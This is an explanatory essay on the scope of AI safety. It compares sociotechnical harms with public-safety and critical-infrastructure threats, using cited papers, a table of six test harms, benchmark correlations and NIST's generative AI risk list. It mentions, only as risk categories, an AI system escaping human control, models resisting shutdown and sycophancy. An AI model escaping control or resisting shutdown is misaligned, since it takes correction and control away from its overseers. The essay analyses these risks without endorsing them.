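# The scope of AI safety: sociotechnical harms and threats to public safety and critical infrastructure

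## The two groups of harm and the ways to draw a line between them

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field disagree about which harms it covers. Some apply the term to nearly any damage an AI system can do, including an unfairly rejected job application, while others reserve it for accidents and attacks that could kill large numbers of people. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports that neither practitioners nor academics have agreed on what makes an AI system safe. It also points out that the answer affects which risks get funding, whose expertise counts and what kind of regulation governments pursue. The scope of a definition, law, institute or company policy is the set of harms it covers.

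Most of the argument about scope concerns two groups of harm. Sociotechnical harms, such as discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and emotional dependence, arise from how an AI system works within social life. Public-safety threats are risks of death, serious injury or major destruction affecting many people, including the failure of critical infrastructure such as power, water, health care, transport and finance. Broad frameworks cover both groups, while narrow ones cover only some kinds of harm, usually physical harms or the most severe ones.

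Six test harms are enough to tell most frameworks apart:

- a hiring filter that marks down women
- a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm
- a cloned voice used to mislead voters
- a faulty controller that blacks out a city
- a model that helps someone attack a water utility
- an AI system that escapes human control

### Sociotechnical harms

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms in them into five categories, a classification that has been influential. It defines harm as what people actually suffer once a system is in use, and attributes it to technical components and social power relations acting together.

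Representational harms occur when a system reproduces beliefs that rank some social groups below others, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women. Allocative harms concern who gets what. For example, a system that matches candidates to jobs may put men's CVs ahead of everyone else's. Shelby and colleagues use the term quality-of-service harm for a product that works worse for some people. Their example is speech recognition, with word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or a person's sense of control. In one case, a woman who had left a controlling partner found her car's air conditioning switching itself off, and after a call with customer support she learned that a second person was using the car's app. Societal harms occur on a large scale,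 as when bots fake a consensus online to sway votes.

Shelby and colleagues' list includes physical harms as well as non-physical ones. Their interpersonal category has a sub-type for diminished health and well-being, which covers both emotional manipulation and collisions caused by algorithms. Their societal category includes the use of algorithms as weapons of war, damage to the built environment and "flash crashes" in financial markets. They warn that one system may cause several harms, and they coded more than one type in about 80% of the articles. They finished extracting data in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their four cases of interpersonal harm involve a photo recommender, a car app, targeted advertising and shopping analytics rather than chatbots.

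### Public safety and critical infrastructure

The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, which Congress enacted in October 2001, defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United ..." that losing them would be debilitating for security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The section's opening findings list telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transportation. The federal government now recognises 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

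The same briefing describes the definition as focused on consequences. A pumping station is critical because of what would happen if it stopped, whether the cause was a storm, a worn bearing, a foreign hacker or a badly trained model. A threat to public safety need not involve infrastructure. A weapon that spreads disease could kill many people while the power grid kept working.

### Sociotechnical as a method

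The word "sociotechnical" has an older meaning that gets confused with the newer one. *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems*, a 2021 paper, traces the older meaning to labour studies in English coal mines after the Second World War. In this sense, the word describes a way of studying any technology together with the people who use it and the institutions around it.

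*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to physical disasters, including Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal. A rubber seal failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but people in several of the teams working on the shuttle already knew that it could, so the useful question was why that knowledge did not stop the launch. The article also applies the method to a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the US incur lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The healthcare case is a sociotechnical harm in both senses, while the shuttle explosion is one only in the sense that a sociotechnical investigation explains it.

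As with the shuttle, someone investigating a blackout would want to know who approved the controller, whether the operators could override it and what the utility had saved on maintenance, even though a blackout is not a sociotechnical harm in the way that a biased hiring filter is. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and argues that nobody can judge safety by looking at the model alone, because safety is a property of the whole system of software, people and organisations.

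Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, apply a sociotechnical approach to safety testing, which they divide into three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects the wider systems it enters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that Weidinger and colleagues meant this partly as common ground for researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, instead start with a hazard analysis from system safety engineering, a discipline that developed around complex machinery, and use it to identify sociotechnical harms. The first step in their procedure is for stakeholders to agree on which losses they want to prevent.

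So an organisation that announces a "sociotechnical approach to safety" has told the public how it will investigate harms, but not yet which ones. The philosopher Seth Lazar used the phrase this way at a Stanford meeting in 2023, to mean technical work combined with an understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

### What safety meant before AI

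Safety science, the discipline behind the standards for aircraft, cars and power stations, has a fairly settled definition of safety: a system is safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a frequent minor injury and a very rare explosion may pose similar risks. Engineers can seldom eliminate risk, so they have to decide how much is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli stress that this is a value judgement that varies between industries. The same software may also be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

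The harms in this definition are mostly visible to an inspector. Under human health, the tradition counts death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological injury such as trauma. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons for the emphasis on physical harm. Nearly everyone agrees that physical harm is bad, so regulators can address it while staying politically neutral, and it is easier to measure than harm to dignity or democracy. The systems of the 1950s to 1980s, when the specialism spread through the nuclear and aviation industries, also had little capacity to cause other kinds of harm.

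Fearnley and Habli use this definition as a baseline and ask how far talk about AI has moved from it. They borrow "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning over time. In the 1970s, bullying meant repeated and intentional aggression by a child against someone weaker. The word later came to cover new kinds of conduct, such as shunning a colleague at work, which Fearnley and Habli call horizontal widening, and milder conduct, such as a single unintended slight, which they call vertical widening. In AI, horizontal widening has added systemic injustice (entrenched discrimination, weakened democracy) and existential risk (human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation). Vertical widening has added anxiety, low mood and dependence on chatbots, which fall below the older threshold for psychological injury.

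Bias and human extinction are both additions to this baseline. This is a problem for anyone who argues that safety originally meant a narrow focus on catastrophes and that fairness was added later. The claim about bias is solid, though Fearnley and Habli themselves note that safety engineers treated injustice as peripheral rather than ignoring it entirely.

Fearnley and Habli's claim about extinction is weaker, because death has always been the central harm in safety science and extinction is death on the largest scale. They answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value, and that it concerns speculative, long-term events. Loss of agency is a new kind of harm. But whether an event is speculative or distant bears on how likely the harm is and when it might come, and a catastrophe that kills people is still harm to health. Fearnley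 and Habli see both benefits and drawbacks in the widening and take no position on whether it is progress.

### Four boundaries and six harms

The simplest way to draw the line is by kind of harm. Fearnley and colleagues assign physical and psychological harm to safety, and social, cultural, political and economic harm to ethics. Some cases still fit both groups. A chatbot that encourages self-harm does its damage through conversation, which makes the harm look sociotechnical, but the result is physical injury, which any safety engineer would count.

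Severity is another way to draw the line, and the American effort to list critical infrastructure shows how a severity threshold can make a list manageable. The Congressional Research Service recounts that a national database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress then required a separate list of priority assets. After 2009, officials tested nominations for that list against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and damage to national security, and by May 2021 it had 1,404 entries. But severity thresholds tend to measure damage one event at a time, while societal harms, as Shelby and colleagues observe, do not necessarily arise from a single incident. For example, a hiring filter could deny many thousands of women one interview each without causing any single event that such a threshold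 would catch.

Harms can be divided by cause, according to whether somebody intended the harm (misuse), the system produced it without anyone intending it (malfunction), or it grew out of social structure as many people adopted the technology. Several official and independent reports sort harms this way, but they disagree on where bias belongs. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, in Dobbe's summary, lists it under malfunctions, next to loss of control. The discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit put it under societal harms, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, classed discriminatory hiring algorithms as accidents, together with self-driving car crashes; Fearnley and colleagues describe both schemes. Bias is hard to classify because it can have different causes. A hiring filter may discriminate because its makers mishandled the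 data, or because it accurately learned the patterns of an unequal labour market, in which case it has not malfunctioned.

The line can also be drawn by date. Kroll and colleagues decline to discuss risk from hypothetical future inventions because, they argue, it draws attention away from how real systems fail. But a boundary based on date shifts over time. Valenzuela and Harding recorded in the discussion at Stanford that fast progress had already led people in AI safety, a field with a reputation for worrying about the distant future, to look at risks five to ten years away. On that timeline, some of the risks that were prospective at the meeting would arise before the end of this decade.

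The six test harms sort as follows.

| Test harm | Kind | Severity | Cause | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring filter that marks down women | Sociotechnical (allocative) | Modest for each applicant, large in total | Malfunction or social structure | Present |
| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Sociotechnical (interpersonal), ending in bodily injury | Up to death, one person at a time | Malfunction | Present |
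| Cloned voice used to mislead voters | Sociotechnical (societal) | No injury; possibly a changed election | Misuse | Present |
| Faulty controller that blacks out a city | Public safety (critical infrastructure) | High | Malfunction | Prospective on this scale |
| Model that helps attack a water utility | Public safety (critical infrastructure) | High if the attack succeeds | Misuse | Depends whether attempts count or only completed damage |
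| AI system that escapes human control | Public safety | Anything from negligible to extinction | Malfunction | Depends how far the system gets |

Sorting the harms by kind puts the hiring filter, the chatbot and the cloned voice in one group and the remaining three in another. Sorting them by cause splits both groups. The cloned voice belongs with the attack on the water utility, because each involves a person with bad intentions and a developer might counter both by monitoring how customers use its model. The chatbot belongs with the blackout, because in each case a product did damage in ordinary use and better testing might have caught the problem.

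Dividing the six examples by severity or timing puts the line in roughly the same place as dividing them by kind, which probably explains why people use "physical", "catastrophic" and "future" interchangeably. But other examples can fit one of these categories and not the others. A self-driving car that kills one pedestrian has caused a physical harm, but the harm is a present one and far below any threshold for mass casualties. A law about physical harm would cover it, while a law about catastrophe would not, and neither would cover the hiring filter.

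## The proposal to count every harm from AI as a safety problem

One way to avoid these boundary problems is to count every harm from AI as a safety problem, as Jacqueline Harding of Stanford and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers propose in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers all six test harms and others, such as the environmental damage from training a model and the treatment of the workers who process its data.

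The definition covers research projects, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini extend it to the choice of experts governments consult about AI safety. Some of the best-known objections to broad definitions are aimed at the idea of a single agency that would police everything from loan software to bioweapons, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not propose.

Many AI safety researchers would probably accept the definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that they often work with a narrower one. Wikipedia's article on AI safety is a small example. Its opening definition covers accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and the article then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

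Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify two narrower conceptions of AI safety. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, justifies its existence in this way, citing the danger that powerful AI with the wrong goals may pose to civilisation. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. Harding and Kirk-Giannini attribute this view to Weidinger and colleagues, but in the words they quote, Weidinger and colleagues make the much weaker claim that safety engineering "inspired" the approach. Taken strictly, the Engineering Conception would also exclude some work on catastrophe, including philosophical arguments about whether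 intelligent agents would tend to seek power.

The call for a wider field had already reached policymakers. In July 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* in the journal *Science*. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large general-purpose models, and AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar's summary of the article, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, stressed the sociotechnical method, but the article also widens the scope of AI safety by including risks to human rights, social justice and democracy among those that safety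 work must address.

### One field or several

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not think current usage can settle how to define AI safety. They instead ask what the concept ought to do and look for the definition that does it best, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. In their view, the concept should explain why typical AI safety projects belong to the same field. It should also help reduce harm from AI indirectly, by influencing which research people fund and which experts governments listen to.

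The first purpose is hard to meet because AI safety researchers do such varied work. Some write philosophy about power-seeking agents, while others build software that spots unusual inputs to a model. A shared aim of preventing harm explains what they have in common better than the Catastrophic Conception does, because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out how a model turns its inputs into outputs, which can help with mild harms as well as severe ones.

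Harding and Kirk-Giannini then argue that the harms themselves are continuous. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the properties of the text it learned from. Anyone who assigns the two outputs to different fields misses this common explanation. They add that many catastrophic scenarios are larger versions of harms that social researchers already study. For instance, AI might permanently strip people of political power by wearing down the same democratic processes that misinformation damages now.

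This is a good argument about causes, and it extends to some remedies, since a developer can filter the training data or train the model to refuse in both cases. It is weaker on later steps, such as evaluating outputs. Judging whether bomb instructions would work requires knowledge of explosives, while judging whether a sentence is hateful requires knowledge of the language and the people it targets. The six test harms also don't all share a cause. A hiring filter may learn its bias from data, but a controller can black out a city because of a bad sensor reading. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous agents.

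The field would then be united only by a shared aim, which can be a weak reason to group work together. Cardiologists and road engineers both try to prevent early deaths, but they belong to separate disciplines.

### Three imagined research communities

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three versions of the AI safety community. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks research projects only by how much harm it expects them to prevent, and governments consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, the community and governments judge projects and experts only by how much they help prevent catastrophic harms from future systems. In the Engineering Scenario, any harm counts, but projects must use engineering methods and governments consult only engineers.

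They conclude that the Safe Scenario would prevent the most harm, because the other two give some useful projects lower priority before anyone has assessed their merits. They also describe a kind of gatekeeping under the Catastrophic Conception. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, only the team that linked its results to future systems would be doing AI safety, and the people most likely to make that link already accept the Catastrophic Conception. Another worry is that companies could talk about distant catastrophe while resisting effective regulation.

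The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the first community ranks projects by expected harm reduction, while the other two do the same with an extra restriction. The first is therefore unlikely to do worse as long as it ranks projects well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that an ideal community would do better without the restrictions. Whether a real community would also do better depends on how well people can rank such different projects.

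They do answer one objection, that work on catastrophic risks would lose priority in a broader field. They reply that it would lose only its *automatic* priority. It will still come first in the Safe Scenario if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, and if it does not, the Catastrophic Scenario is the more dangerous arrangement. They suspect that it does not prevent more harm, but they give no estimate.

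In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, responds to a related objection, that talk of extinction usefully focuses attention and funding. She argues that this focus becomes counterproductive once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust in the field, and that visible short-term benefits can help to justify long-term spending. She and Balint Gyevnar also reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing some risk. The Catastrophic Conception therefore describes the peer-reviewed literature poorly, although the review leaves out the forums where people worried about extinction do much of their writing.

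Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical requests are more modest than their theory. They think researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should publish in the same places and attend the same conferences. They also think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders should consider projects that never mention catastrophe. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, a 2024 document that builds on Lazar and Nelson, acknowledges past conflict between the two groups but finds significant overlap in the outcomes they want.

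Adopting the definition may not change much by itself. *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) also defines the field by the harms that AI systems cause, yet the approaches it lists are mostly technical: giving systems ethical goals, supervising models more capable than people, interpretability, and ensuring that powerful systems do not resist being shut down. Few of them were developed with biased hiring in mind.

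### The case for separate names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, wants different projects to have different names. He told the news site Semafor in March 2024 that stopping AI from killing everyone is a different project from making sure that banks use AI to make fair loans. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation known for its work on existential risks, made a milder version of the point, saying that people should use the word "deepfakes" when that is what they mean.

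Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, collected these views and added his own comparison with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers from physical harm. If OSHA also had to prevent discrimination at work, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions, he argues, the job would be too much for any single agency or profession. He also thinks that mixing bioweapons with disputes over the ethnic diversity of AI-generated images would make the whole subject partisan.

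The comparison with OSHA makes a sensible point about agencies, but it works partly because another US agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, handles discrimination at work. Workers therefore don't lose protection when OSHA leaves discrimination alone. An AI safety agency with a narrow remit would leave a gap unless another body had the authority and money to handle the remaining harms. The comparison is also a weak argument against a broad research field, which can include many specialists who never do each other's jobs.

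The worry about politics has proved better founded. The blog post *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, written by someone sympathetic to concern about extinction, says that the Trump administration and technology companies have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss it, and that early work on racial and gender bias made this easier. This is one writer's account, and opponents of regulation might have found another insult if the field had never worked on bias.

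The two camps also disagree about the history of AI safety. Albergotti writes that for most of the preceding decade the term belonged to a small group concerned with largely theoretical catastrophes, and that researchers on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Nelson told him that foundational work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that the British AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Neither account fully fits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote. It concentrated on unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design, which includes much besides extinction but excludes deliberate misuse.

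Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected that it stretched "safety" beyond threats to life and limb to human rights and the UN's development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun", as he put it in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023). In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024), he called the result a "highly unstructured list of concerns" and said that the real work lay in turning it into regulation. Unlike Yudkowsky, however, he also considered the existential-risk framing unduly restrictive, and he hoped the long list meant governments were backing away from that framing.

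His Oxford colleague Brent Mittelstadt made the opposite complaint about the same summit, saying that it had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so ignored years of research on present harms. Both men can be right, since governments can list every value in a declaration and then work on only a few. A broad definition is therefore weak evidence that governments will work on everything it covers.

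### What widening has brought so far

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in applying the word "safety" to more kinds of harm. The first is that developers who look for more kinds of harm can see how risks interact and where reducing one increases another. The second concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago, and most safety cases deal with physical harm. When more harms are under discussion, a developer has to state which ones the safety case covers, whom the system might hurt and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

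Fearnley and Habli list overload, vagueness and factional conflict as drawbacks of the proposal. They quote Tasioulas and Albergotti on including social injustice, but they report a backlash against including existential risk too. Some researchers on safe and responsible AI do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the movements closely linked to concern about existential risk. Fearnley and Habli think some lines between fields are worth keeping because these lines help people decide who is responsible for preventing a harm, who answers for it afterwards and which methods to use.

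Their point about safety cases supports a broad definition less than it seems to. Safety cases bring clarity because they require the developer to name the harms, which is what Aguirre asks people to do in ordinary speech. A regulator could require this under a broad definition, a narrow one, or one in between, such as York's proposal to add only psychological harm.

### Telling safety apart from better products

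Under the Safety Conception, a project qualifies by its aim, which almost anyone can claim to have. A company that makes its model more accurate can truthfully say that mistakes cause harm and that it has reduced them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting such general improvements as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the same term to companies that talk about distant catastrophe to avoid regulation, so each definition of AI safety can be accused of making safetywashing easier.

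Ren and colleagues define AI safety, for machine-learning research, as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general gains in capability. To apply this definition, they took the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They then calculated the first principal component, the single weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models, and used each model's value on it as a capability score. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

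A correlation near 100% means more capable models nearly always score better on safety, so a company can improve its safety score just by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts; researchers use it to study the supervision of very capable models | 88.8% |
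| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding biased guesses when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

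These results give little support to people who want to exclude bias from AI safety. Scores on the three bias tests in the table are only weakly related to capability, so a company cannot count on a bigger model to improve them. Scores on the weapons test tend to get worse as models become more capable. The tests that fail as separate measures of safety, because their scores rise with capability, are those for avoiding misconceptions, pleasing users and supervising very capable models. The last of these is a favourite topic among people concerned about advanced AI. Some bias tests also track capability. Another version of BBQ, in which the facts are available, has a correlation of 76.8%, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety measure. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but anyone can repeat the method on newer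 models.

The test is a useful guide to research, because developers will work on general capability anyway. But using it to define safety has the odd effect of excluding research on any harm that shrinks as models improve, even though the harm continues until the better models arrive. If a model misinforms someone about a medicine this year, next year's version doesn't help them. A defender of the Safety Conception could also reply that a community that ranked projects by the harm they prevent would give little credit for improvements that were coming regardless. To do this, the community would need to know what would have happened without each project, which is often hard to establish.

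### Questions that preventing harm does not answer

Some researchers on power and justice have their own reasons for avoiding the word "safety", and Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede part of their case. They say that work on who holds power and whether that power is legitimate is not naturally described as reducing harm, and they cite Lazar's own work as an example. They say the same of transparency, if people are owed an explanation of important decisions whether or not it prevents future harm. They also say that accountability mainly serves justice for people whom a system has already harmed.

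Safety research, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, mostly takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that someone can measure it. People who dispute what fairness means are still debating those assumptions. In the case of the hiring filter, a safety researcher would measure how often it marks down women and try to reduce the number. Even if the researcher succeeded completely, rejected applicants could still ask why software was making the decision, what explanation the employer owed them and how they could challenge the result.

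This need not split the field, because one project can serve two disciplines, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out. The critics worry that the vocabulary of safety will take over. Writers in The Conversation objected to the theme of the 2023 summit because it risked turning AI regulation into a set of technical problems for experts in industry and government, with too little room for democratic debate. On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, including harm to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, noted the applause for her attention to current harms but was uneasy that she had still based policy on the idea of safe AI.

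Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, make a similar argument about chatbots with humanlike manners. They argue that discussing the resulting harms in terms of safety treats them as malfunctions or user mistakes, to be remedied with a technical adjustment or a warning label. They prefer to speak of accountability, which treats the harms as structural and leads to outside regulation. The objection applies more to the engineering definition than to Lazar and Nelson, who want AI safety to include the study of institutions and power. Still, a legal right not to suffer discrimination does not depend on how much harm the discrimination did, and a field that ranks everything by harm could overlook this.

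### Ranking unlike harms

The Safe Scenario depends on a community being able to tell whether a project on biased hiring would prevent more harm than one on engineered disease. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no method for making this comparison. The example below uses invented numbers to show what it involves.

Suppose one project repairs a hiring filter that would have denied interviews to 3,000 women. If reviewers count each lost interview as a tenth of a unit of harm, the project is certain to avert 300 units. A second project lowers the chance of a 1,000,000-unit disaster by 1 in 1,000, so it averts 1,000 units on average and ranks first. But if the true reduction is 1 in 10,000, the second project averts only 100 units on average and ranks second. The two projects tie at a reduction of 3 in 10,000.

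A reviewer can still rank the projects when the size of the reduction is uncertain. If the reviewer assigns probability *p* to the larger reduction and 1 − *p* to the smaller one, the expected value of the disaster project is 1,000*p* + 100(1 − *p*) units. That exceeds 300 whenever *p* is above 2/9 (about 22%), so even a reviewer who is 75% sure of the smaller reduction should fund the disaster project.

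*p* is hard to determine because nobody can repeat the disaster thousands of times with and without the project. One panel might settle on 10% and another on 50%. They would then rank the projects differently, and no experiment could show which panel was right. The units are just as open to dispute. If reviewers count a lost interview as four-tenths of a unit instead of one-tenth, the hiring project is worth 1,200 units and ranks higher even on the optimistic estimate for the other project.

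Reviewers may also favour what they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. They offer this as a reason for the broad definition, but it weakens their assurance that work on catastrophic risks would keep whatever priority it deserved. A panel under pressure to show results would lean towards the hiring project even if the other project were better. A frightening scenario could have the opposite effect, and which effect is stronger in practice is an empirical question.

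One response is to set separate budgets. Suppose a funder can pay for ten projects, each as valuable as the example of its type, and their effects add together.

| Projects funded | Units averted if each disaster project cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000 | Units averted if each cuts it by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten on hiring | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Ten on the disaster | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Five on each | 6,500 | 2,000 |

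The even split never gives the best result or the worst. Funders who trusted their own probabilities would not choose it, because on average they would do at least as well by putting all their money into the type of project they ranked higher. It makes more sense for funders who doubt their estimates, or whose priorities would swing each time the panel changed. Its disadvantage is also smaller than the table suggests if the tenth project on a problem achieves less than the first, as often happens.

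Separate budgets suit public bodies with duties to particular people. An agency that handles discrimination complaints cannot tell a rejected applicant that it spent the money on biosecurity because biosecurity ranked higher. But separate budgets work badly for techniques that would help both groups, such as better ways to remove dangerous and hateful material from training data, because each budget holder might wait for the other to pay. A funder could create a third budget for such work and keep all three separate while still following Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice on shared conferences and journals.

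## Three catalogues that list both groups of harm

A catalogue can list both groups of harm without ranking them or dividing a budget between them. Three well-known ones do so: the Generative AI Profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency; the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and the International AI Safety Report, which a group of governments commissioned. Each has its own rule for what to include, although the three are superficially similar.

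### The twelve risks in NIST's profile

In January 2023 NIST released a voluntary framework to help organisations in any sector manage the risks of AI. In July 2024 it added a companion for generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text, images and audio. The companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), lists twelve risks in alphabetical order, so weapons come first only because NIST lists them under "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

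The 2023 framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and "fair with harmful bias managed". The Profile links each risk to the relevant characteristics. The last column below shows which risks NIST links to "safe".

| Risk | What it covers | Linked to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons | Yes |
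| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents confidently | Yes |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice to self-harm or commit crimes | Yes |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | Yes |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that models need | Yes |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, overly uniform output | No |
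| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement, needless distrust | Yes |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and deliberate disinformation | Yes |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying, exposure of trade secrets | No |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent | Yes |
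| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted data and software from third parties | Yes |

NIST lists bias alongside weapons but does not link it to safety, although it does link carbon emissions to safety. NIST doesn't explain its links, so any single one may not mean much. Taken at face value, though, the Profile groups both kinds of harm under trustworthiness. This is a good precedent for managing them together, but it gives little support to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to call them both safety.

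NIST says it limited the list to risks with an existing base of evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This explains why the list has no entry for an AI system that escapes human control. The weapons entry fits this rule less well. It starts with what generative AI may do "in the future", and it cites research from the time which found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. Perhaps NIST kept the entry because the possible damage is so large, but that would be a different criterion, and escape from human control would meet it too.

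Critical infrastructure isn't one of the twelve risks either, but an appendix includes its disruption in the definition of an AI incident, alongside injury, violations of human rights and damage to property or the environment. The main list mostly covers what a model produces or makes easier, not what gets damaged, so an attack on a water utility belongs under information security, as does an attack on any other business. A blackout caused by a faulty controller has no obvious place on the list. One of the Profile's suggested actions is to assess safety to physical environments, and NIST tagged it "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", which suggests that nothing on the list fitted.

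In a footnote, NIST groups the risks another way, based partly on an early version of the International AI Safety Report. It puts bias under malfunctions, weapons and hacking under misuse, environmental damage under societal risks, and privacy under all three. It also puts human-AI configuration, which includes emotional entanglement with a chatbot, under misuse. That is odd, because a user can become attached to a chatbot that is working as its maker intended.

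### What NIST suggests doing about them

The Profile lists 212 suggested actions, each tagged with one or more risks. Information integrity is tagged on more than 70 actions, the most of any risk, followed by bias on 57, CBRN weapons on 31 and environmental impacts on 4. These counts are a poor measure of NIST's priorities because the public working group that advised NIST confined itself to governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracking where content came from). Many of the information-integrity actions concern provenance.

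Of the 31 actions for CBRN weapons, 14 are also tagged for bias. They include commissioning independent evaluations, checking training data for both problems and rechecking a model when someone adapts it to a new field. This overlap fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that very different harms can share causes and remedies. But it is limited, since most of the shared actions are general good practice and the specialised work is separate.

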